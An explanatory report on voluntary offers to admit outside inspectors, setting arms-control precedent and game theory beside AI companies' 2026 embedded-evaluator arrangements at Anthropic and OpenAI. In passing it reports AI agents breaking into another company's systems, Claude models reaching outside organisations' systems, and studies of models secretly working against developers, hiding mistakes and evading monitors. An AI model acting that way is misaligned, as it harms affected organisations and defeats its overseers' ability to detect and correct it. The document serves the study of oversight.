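# Unilateral offers to admit outside inspectors, in arms control and in AI development

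## What does it mean to admit outside inspectors before a treaty requires it?

States and companies sometimes let outsiders check what they are doing before any treaty or law requires it. Governments made such offers about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, made a similar pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A party that admits inspectors early often hopes that others will believe what it says about itself and that its rivals will do the same.

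Accepting inspection is riskiest when only one side does it, because inspectors see things that a competitor or an enemy would like to know. Rivals may all prefer a world in which everyone is inspected, yet each may refuse to be the only one. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, finds that states worry that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that companies worry that competitors will learn the insights on which their lead depends. A treaty or a law could require everyone to admit inspectors at the same time, but it would take years, while a unilateral offer can take effect at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policy moves more slowly than AI. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

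### Unilateral, reciprocal and conditional promises

Suppose two states each have a laboratory that the other distrusts. If the first state promises to admit foreign scientists next month whatever the other does, it has made a *unilateral commitment*, which one party makes and carries out without waiting for an agreement with others. If it also publicly invites its rival to do the same, it has made a *reciprocal offer*. It will still admit the scientists if the rival refuses, but the refusal will be visible. If it will admit the scientists only after the rival has admitted some, or will send them home if the rival doesn't follow within a year, it has made a *conditional commitment*, which takes effect, or stays in effect, only if specified parties take a specified action.

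A state's unilateral promise can have legal force. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, addresses such promises in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Under these principles, a declaration can create legal obligations for the state that makes it, but does not by itself oblige any other state to do anything. The principles apply only to states, and a company's pledge falls under ordinary domestic law.

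### What the outsider sees, and who decides what to publish

*Inspection*, the broadest term, means outsiders' access to sites, records, systems or staff to check a claim. In arms control, inspectors look at physical things such as weapons, stores and reactors, and usually report to a government or an international body under rules the parties agreed beforehand. AI companies admit outsiders under several arrangements, which differ greatly in what they let outsiders see.

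A *model test* gives the narrowest view. An evaluator puts questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyses its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Harack notes that developers generally let evaluators see only the model's answers, not the training data, the algorithms or the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). Time is also short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model after the two had agreed on five. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more days are often necessary. No common rule covers publication. Some evaluators post their full reports, but many results reach the public only through the developer's "system card" for a new model, often with little detail on the methods.

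*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of audits, defines an *audit* as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The access lets an auditor examine records and procedures that questioning the model would not reveal. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, and at the upper end the auditor aims to rule out deception as well as honest error. Present practice falls short of this. Developers grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of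 the result.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, in which evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. The case for this access rests largely on timing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wants such work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it, because a test just before release cannot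 show what a model did inside the company months before.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies differ in how much control they have over what they publish. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have access at Anthropic roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Under the terms of OpenAI's November 2026 pilot, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The labels also overlap, since an embedded evaluator may run model tests or carry out an audit. It is safer to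 judge an arrangement by what the outsider saw and who could stop publication than by its name.

### Why a first move can work in one game and fail in another

Whether an offer to admit inspectors can persuade a rival to open up too depends on what the rival gains by staying closed. Two simple games illustrate this. The numbers in both tables are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

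In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does best by staying closed while the other opens up:

| | B admits inspectors | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits inspectors** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A stays closed** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B admits inspectors, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by staying closed. If B stays closed, A gets 0 by admitting inspectors and 1 by staying closed. A is therefore one point better off staying closed in either case. The same holds for B, so both stay closed and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both admitted inspectors. If A admits inspectors first and B can see it, B still stays closed because that gives it 4 rather than 3, and A gets 0 instead of 1.

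The *assurance game* below differs in only one payoff. Staying closed while the other company opens is now worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers grow suspicious of the one company that refuses.

| | B admits inspectors | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits inspectors** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A stays closed** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to open if B opens (3 against 2) and to stay closed if B stays closed (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and doubt about what the other will do keeps the players in the worse one. If A thinks B will open with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from opening and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from staying closed. A should therefore open only if *p* is above one half. If A visibly opens first, B no longer has any doubt, compares 3 with 2, and opens too. Because A can foresee this, it can safely go first.

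Many writers call this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them keep their places and get nothing if one runs off after a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, stresses how fragile cooperation is even there. A hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them fear that he will leave, which makes them likelier to leave first. A first move therefore helps only if the rival sees it, expects it to last and really does prefer mutual openness. (An act that an untrustworthy party would find too expensive to imitate, a *costly signal*, is one way to earn that belief.)

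Jervis lists what makes cooperation more likely and gives the most weight to how much a side loses if it is exploited. Suppose that managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, raises the payoff for opening alone from 0 to 0.5. To justify opening in the assurance game, A then only needs to believe that B will open with a probability *p* above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, staying closed is still the better choice at every value of *p*.

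Exchanging promises does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. A note in *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* points out that players cannot rely on the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate." If a player does feel bound by it, the payoffs have changed and it is a different game. But according to Jervis, refusing to cooperate is no longer the only rational response when the game is repeated indefinitely. Reciprocity still requires information. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argues that the likelihood of cooperation depends partly on whether each side can tell cooperation from defection. Inspectors can provide that information, so rivals who cannot yet agree to admit them also lack the best means of checking any other bargain.

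Writers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the first to slowing down: everyone may be safer if all slow together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same view into a formula for two competing economies, *i* and *j*:

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *m<sub>i</sub>* − *ψm<sub>j</sub>*

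Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is the security of economy *i*, *m* is AI capability, and *ψ* > 0 is the weight that *i* puts on its rival's capability. If safety work slows the growth of capability, each side cuts that work to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an opposing argument, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They argue that a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. The dispute is largely about how heavily leaders weigh falling behind against a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

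Inspection may follow a different logic from slowing down. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. The stag hunt seems to fit inspection up to a point. Admitting evaluators does not in itself slow a company's training of its next model. In the formula, inspection could hurt the company by taking up staff time, which lowers *m<sub>i</sub>*, or by leaking secrets, which raises *m<sub>j</sub>*. If both effects are small, a rival gains little by refusing inspection. But if evaluators' findings can delay a release, admitting them amounts to a partial promise to slow down, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

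### Three aims that need separate tests

A party may admit inspectors simply to prove its own conduct, which can succeed even if no rival follows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason of this kind. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish evidence and conclusions.

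Whether an offer induces rivals to match it is harder to establish. A rival that admits inspectors a month later may have responded to the offer, to an accident, or to government pressure that was already building. But the benefits are larger if rivals do match it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditing has some benefits even if only some companies take part, but that the full benefits need wide participation, which can also discourage companies from cutting corners.

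The remaining aim is to build the practice that a later treaty or law would use. Someone has to work out what evaluators may see, how they report and who pays them, and Anthropic concedes that none of this is settled yet. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later realistically demand. Generous early terms could make strict rules look feasible, but weak ones may become the most that companies will accept.

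These aims can also conflict. A company that wants to prove its own conduct should accept the strictest inspection terms it can, while one that mainly wants rivals to join might offer lighter terms that a reluctant competitor could easily copy. For a future treaty, common terms may matter more than strict ones, because inspectors' findings have to be comparable from one place to another.

### What a treaty adds, and where companies differ from states

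Under a unilateral offer, the host decides which rooms to open, whether a locked cabinet counts as a breach, and when the visit ends. A treaty puts duties on every party that joins. It can also provide a dispute procedure for a party that suspects cheating, whereas an invited inspector may have no remedy except publicity. A treaty can set conditions on leaving, too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a state withdraw but requires it to give three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council, and to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors and that no authority stands above states to make them keep their word, and no treaty removes that problem.

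Unlike states, companies have an authority above them. A government can change the payoffs for all of its developers at once by making inspection compulsory, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on governments to require other leading developers to match Anthropic's step. Governments have mostly not used this power so far. NPR found no law that mandates third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Courts can enforce a contract between a company and its evaluator. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and Harack expects them to avoid products they cannot trust. Staff can also apply pressure. Axios reports that in 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

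Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies on the pace of development are legally challenging and will need government support. A unilateral commitment requires no agreement between competitors, which may be one reason a company would start there. American and Chinese developers also have no common government that could order both to admit inspectors, so they face the same problem that states do.

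## What did AI companies promise in 2026, and what access did they give?

Anthropic's pledge appears in an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Amodei argues for slowing AI down. AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, and he fears that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also took the July attack on Hugging Face as a warning. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, so he doesn't treat this as OpenAI's problem alone.

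### The pledge of 12 September and OpenAI's match

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order: AI companies admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the first step, each company gives an embedded team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) both during training and in finished models. Amodei writes that Anthropic "is unilaterally committing to this step now", and he wants governments to make other leading developers match it.

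Anthropic's commitment is strictly unilateral because its wording doesn't depend on what OpenAI or Google does. It is also a reciprocal offer, because Amodei proposed the same step for every frontier company. The word "ongoing" rules out a single visit, and "employee-like" gives outsiders a standard for judging the access a company later provides. But the commitment sets no number of evaluators and mentions METR only as an example. Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

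Amodei regards embedding evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. If companies agreed to limit how fast they improve their models, evaluators already working inside could confirm that they were complying. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank supervisor acts for a regulator with legal powers, while an evaluator at Anthropic has only the rights that the company grants.

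Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day with what Mowshowitz describes as a pledge that OpenAI would do the same. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes the phrase "employee-like access" from his response. Altman therefore accepted Anthropic's standard as well as the general idea, and critics later held OpenAI to that phrase.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. According to Reuters, OpenAI also said that month that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Assessors would control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information.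 An agreed scope suits a single test, but it fits less easily with employee-like access, because a company's own risk staff can follow a problem into areas nobody listed beforehand.

### Accenture and the White House Accord

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It would assess alignment, test safeguards and carry out red-teaming, which means trying to make AI systems misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture planned to do similar work for other developers. Six days after the essay, Anthropic had a partner and a budget, but it said the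 exact details were "still being worked out". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group, which raised doubts about the evaluator's independence.

On 29 September, more companies made a looser promise about outside scrutiny. President Trump met the leaders of major AI companies and unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) signed it. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the same phrase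 but says Trump encouraged companies to do this, which sounds weaker than a pledge.

On either reading, the phrase requires much less than Amodei's first step. It mentions neither continuing access nor work inside the company, and a yearly review of a developer's written safety procedures by a firm could plausibly satisfy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless describes the Accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. That fairly describes the Accord's direction, but a company could comply with it fully and still give outsiders far less than Altman had promised.

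### The bargaining over publication

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI sought tighter terms than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the parties had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

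The companies' fear is reasonable, but it is hard to address without weakening the inspection. Suppose a company's method of rewarding a model in training teaches it to hide mistakes. An evaluator would need to describe the method to explain the risk, but a competitor might want to copy it because it also makes models more capable. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

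By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report of significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

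These answers leave much of Reuters' account unrefuted. Its sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much evaluators can publish under such a clause depends heavily on who decides what counts as confidential.

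On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reports. That month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could be allowed to interview staff and still learn little from them.

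### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. The six METR employees also received company hardware and office space. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. In return, the team accepts binding confidentiality duties and keeps its work separate from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

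The exclusions cover customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design). Of these, architecture matters most for safety because it may affect how a model behaves and how well outsiders can monitor it. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it, so METR's access to those details depends on Anthropic's judgement in each case.

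The redaction right appears to work similarly. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that it covers information such as customer data, privileged material and certain architecture details. Because Anthropic fixed these categories in advance, it would be harder to use them to suppress an embarrassing but unrelated finding.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the first level, as Reuters describes it, evaluators conduct narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

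SecureBio is at the first level. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights when this review is finished. Letting a new evaluator earn trust this way may be sensible, but an evaluator that wants more access or wider publication rights has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

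Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These presumably included its partnership with Accenture, although Anthropic had said a month earlier that Accenture's access as an evaluator would be "comparable to an employee's". By its own account, Anthropic had therefore met the standard in the September pledge for one team, METR's. METR did not immediately comment on the announcement, so most of what the public knew about these terms that day came from Anthropic.

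### OpenAI's pilot of 16 November

OpenAI had let outsiders work on its premises before either company made its September pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it.

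The later programme is larger. On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said the four organisations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists these resources as saved versions of models from during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff.

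The assessors have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR plans to examine OpenAI's monitoring, as well as misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. As described publicly, it is closer to technical assistance than to inspection.

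Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the access covers only agreed claims and particular models and evaluation periods. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names.

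The following table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic. The METR entries draw on Reuters, CNA and Clubic, and the Apollo entries draw on Apollo Research, Mowshowitz and UA.News.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **People** | Six | Six |
| **Duration** | "Ongoing" under the September pledge; no end date reported | Four months |
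| **Systems** | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant code and data, test results and monitoring systems |
| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest others |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, with case-by-case exceptions for architecture | Material outside the agreed scope, and anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
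| **Redactions** | Anthropic may require them within narrow categories fixed in advance, but cannot veto findings | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Disclosure of limits** | METR may publicly dispute redactions without revealing the withheld content | Apollo may explain limits on its work, the effect of redactions and any refusal by OpenAI to attest to a statement |

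The publication rights in the two columns are fairly similar. Both evaluators can reach conclusions that the company dislikes and tell readers that something is missing. Their access differs more, because Anthropic lists what METR may not see and says it opens most of the rest, while OpenAI lists what Apollo may see. If Apollo found signs of trouble in a model outside the agreed list, it would have to ask for more access, whereas METR could probably start looking at once.

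METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its access differs between them. At Anthropic, its access resembles that of the risk assessment teams. At OpenAI, its alignment assessment covers one training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run and decide which searches and experiments to try, but it cannot choose to examine a different run.

Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not authorised as a contact, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would apply, for example, to an unauthorised engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test. Apollo would also need independent proof or OpenAI's formal attestation before publishing what she said. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the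 refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Part of this rule is defensible, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened, and an official answer gives the public a statement for which OpenAI is accountable. But the rule also prevents unauthorised employees from discussing a concern in any depth with Apollo without the company's knowledge, which is a serious drawback when the concern is about the company's own conduct. OpenAI introduced the rule only weeks after two dismissed employees had linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators.

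### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that OpenAI promised access like an employee's and delivered something much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In her view, employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and an evaluator who depends on approved contacts and has no Slack access has much less access than an employee.

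Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It also compares METR's assignment with METR's October proposal, which said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had outlined.

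On 29 September Apollo Research called for evaluators with "employee-equivalent access". EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said that its own pilot did not offer access comparable to the "employee-like" standard. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and does not say where Meinke made his remark, so his exact words deserve some caution. The assessors' accounts are still some of the strongest evidence, because evaluators who want further work at OpenAI have little reason to understate their access. UA.News reports that Apollo also called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

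OpenAI defended the depth of the access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were receiving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". In a statement published by Boise State Public Radio, a spokesperson said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that there was a process for getting official statements about things they had learned informally.

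This reply shows that the limits are negotiable, but not that the access is employee-like. The lack of an industry standard doesn't help OpenAI much either, because Altman had already chosen a standard when he made the pledge. A four-month assignment restricted to agreed claims and authorised contacts is not "ongoing, employee-like access" in any ordinary sense. The pilot is still clearly better than OpenAI's practice in July. It involves more people for longer, and Apollo can tell the public how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently.

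It is unclear whether OpenAI regards the pilot as a first step in keeping Altman's promise or as a substitute for it. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase and says more embedded work will follow. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented it as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise, which it has plausibly kept, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one. The terms OpenAI offers when Apollo's four months end will be better evidence of its intentions than its statements so far.

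Observers also disagree about how voluntary the pilot was. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for acting when nobody was forcing it to. ITPro reads OpenAI's reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, and reports that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". If both are partly right, it is hard to treat the pilot simply as a response to Anthropic.

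### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers

The other large American developers had given evaluators some access before September, mostly in older forms. METR says it has piloted assessments of frontier risks with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that xAI, among others, has given it access to models for evaluations and research. In May 2026 Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark model for sabotage, covert actions and attempts to evade oversight, but this was a test of the model and did not place Apollo's staff inside Meta.

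The leaders of these companies took different positions after Amodei's essay. Musk backed the call for a slowdown, according to ITPro, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that each company is responsible for its own products and should not release one it doubts is safe. AFP reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI went beyond general approval by signing the Accord, but Microsoft is not on NPR's list of signatories.

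None of these statements promised employee-like access, and reporters that autumn described in detail only the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not show that the other companies refused. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated for weeks before they announced terms with METR and Apollo, and another developer could be doing the same without publicity.

No Chinese developer signed the Accord, whose signatories were all American companies. Amodei addressed his first step to every frontier company, but the governments most likely to impose the legal requirement he called for have no authority over laboratories in China. His essay discusses China mainly under the third step, coordination between governments, where he expects verification to be a serious challenge. A Chinese developer could choose to admit outside evaluators, but neither Anthropic's pledge nor the Accord requires it to.

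### What embedded teams have published

OpenAI's summer pilot, which predates the September pledges, is the clearest example of outsiders working inside a developer and publishing what they found. METR and Redwood released their summary on 22 October. They had found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents, and OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, so the public saw only a small part of the work.

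Three researchers, two of them from METR, had also spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They published a report in August. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A longer stay could ease that problem but would not remove it if the volume of records grows as quickly as the use of agents.

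Apollo had not yet published its findings in early December. It plans one report on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use of models and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will state which questions Apollo could not assess. At Anthropic, the October announcements described what METR was free to publish. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems. A report on those incidents would be a demanding test of the new terms, because METR would have to publish an account of Anthropic's failures.

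## How can accepting inspection change what a rival believes?

Any AI company can announce that it takes safety seriously, so a competitor learns almost nothing from the announcement. An offer to admit inspectors may be more informative, because inspection is riskier for a company with something to hide. Economists and political scientists have studied such costly signals for half a century, and their models can be used to work out fairly precisely when an offer like this should change an observer's mind.

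### Why the cost has to differ between honest and dishonest parties

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) provides the basic model, in which an employer can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive, so the employer looks at something that takes effort to acquire, such as education. In Spence's example, less productive applicants do work worth 1 and more productive applicants do work worth 2. A level *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive applicants *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

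A less productive applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so won't get educated if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − *y*\*/2 with education, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the more productive applicants to get educated, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

The sorting depends on education costing productive applicants less than it costs others. If it cost everyone the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 raises a productive applicant's cost from 0.55 to 0.95, but the employer learns nothing more. An offer of inspection can likewise inform a rival without hurting an honest party much, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one considerably more.

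The job applicants in Spence's signaling model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for truthful signals. States and large AI companies deal with the same rivals and governments for years, so they can risk their reputations as well as their money.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands*, for instance with a public promise that will lose them support at home if they break it, or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Tying their hands gives leaders who would like to break the promise a reason to keep it. A purely sunk cost doesn't change later incentives, and it is informative only if some kinds of leader would have refused to incur it. Scholars typically treat commitment and signalling as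 alternatives, according to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, but an offer of inspection can do both.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types, based on when the signaller incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. A state that builds a military base abroad to show it will defend an ally sinks the cost of construction and also takes on *instalment costs*, the future costs of maintaining the base. The signaller incurs *reducible costs* at once but can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four types to AI. The table gives some of its examples.

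| Type of cost | When the signaller pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Later | Yes: only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| **Sunk** | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| **Instalment** | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
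| **Reducible** | At once | Yes: keeping its word offsets the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Anthropic's programme mixes several of these. Amodei's public pledge tied the company's hands, because a retreat from "employee-like access" would embarrass it. The hardware and office space for METR's team are sunk costs, though small ones. Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation capacity is an instalment cost, but the company could stop paying. Quek notes this weakness in instalments that the signaller can escape, and such instalments may need to be backed by a commitment that ties its hands.

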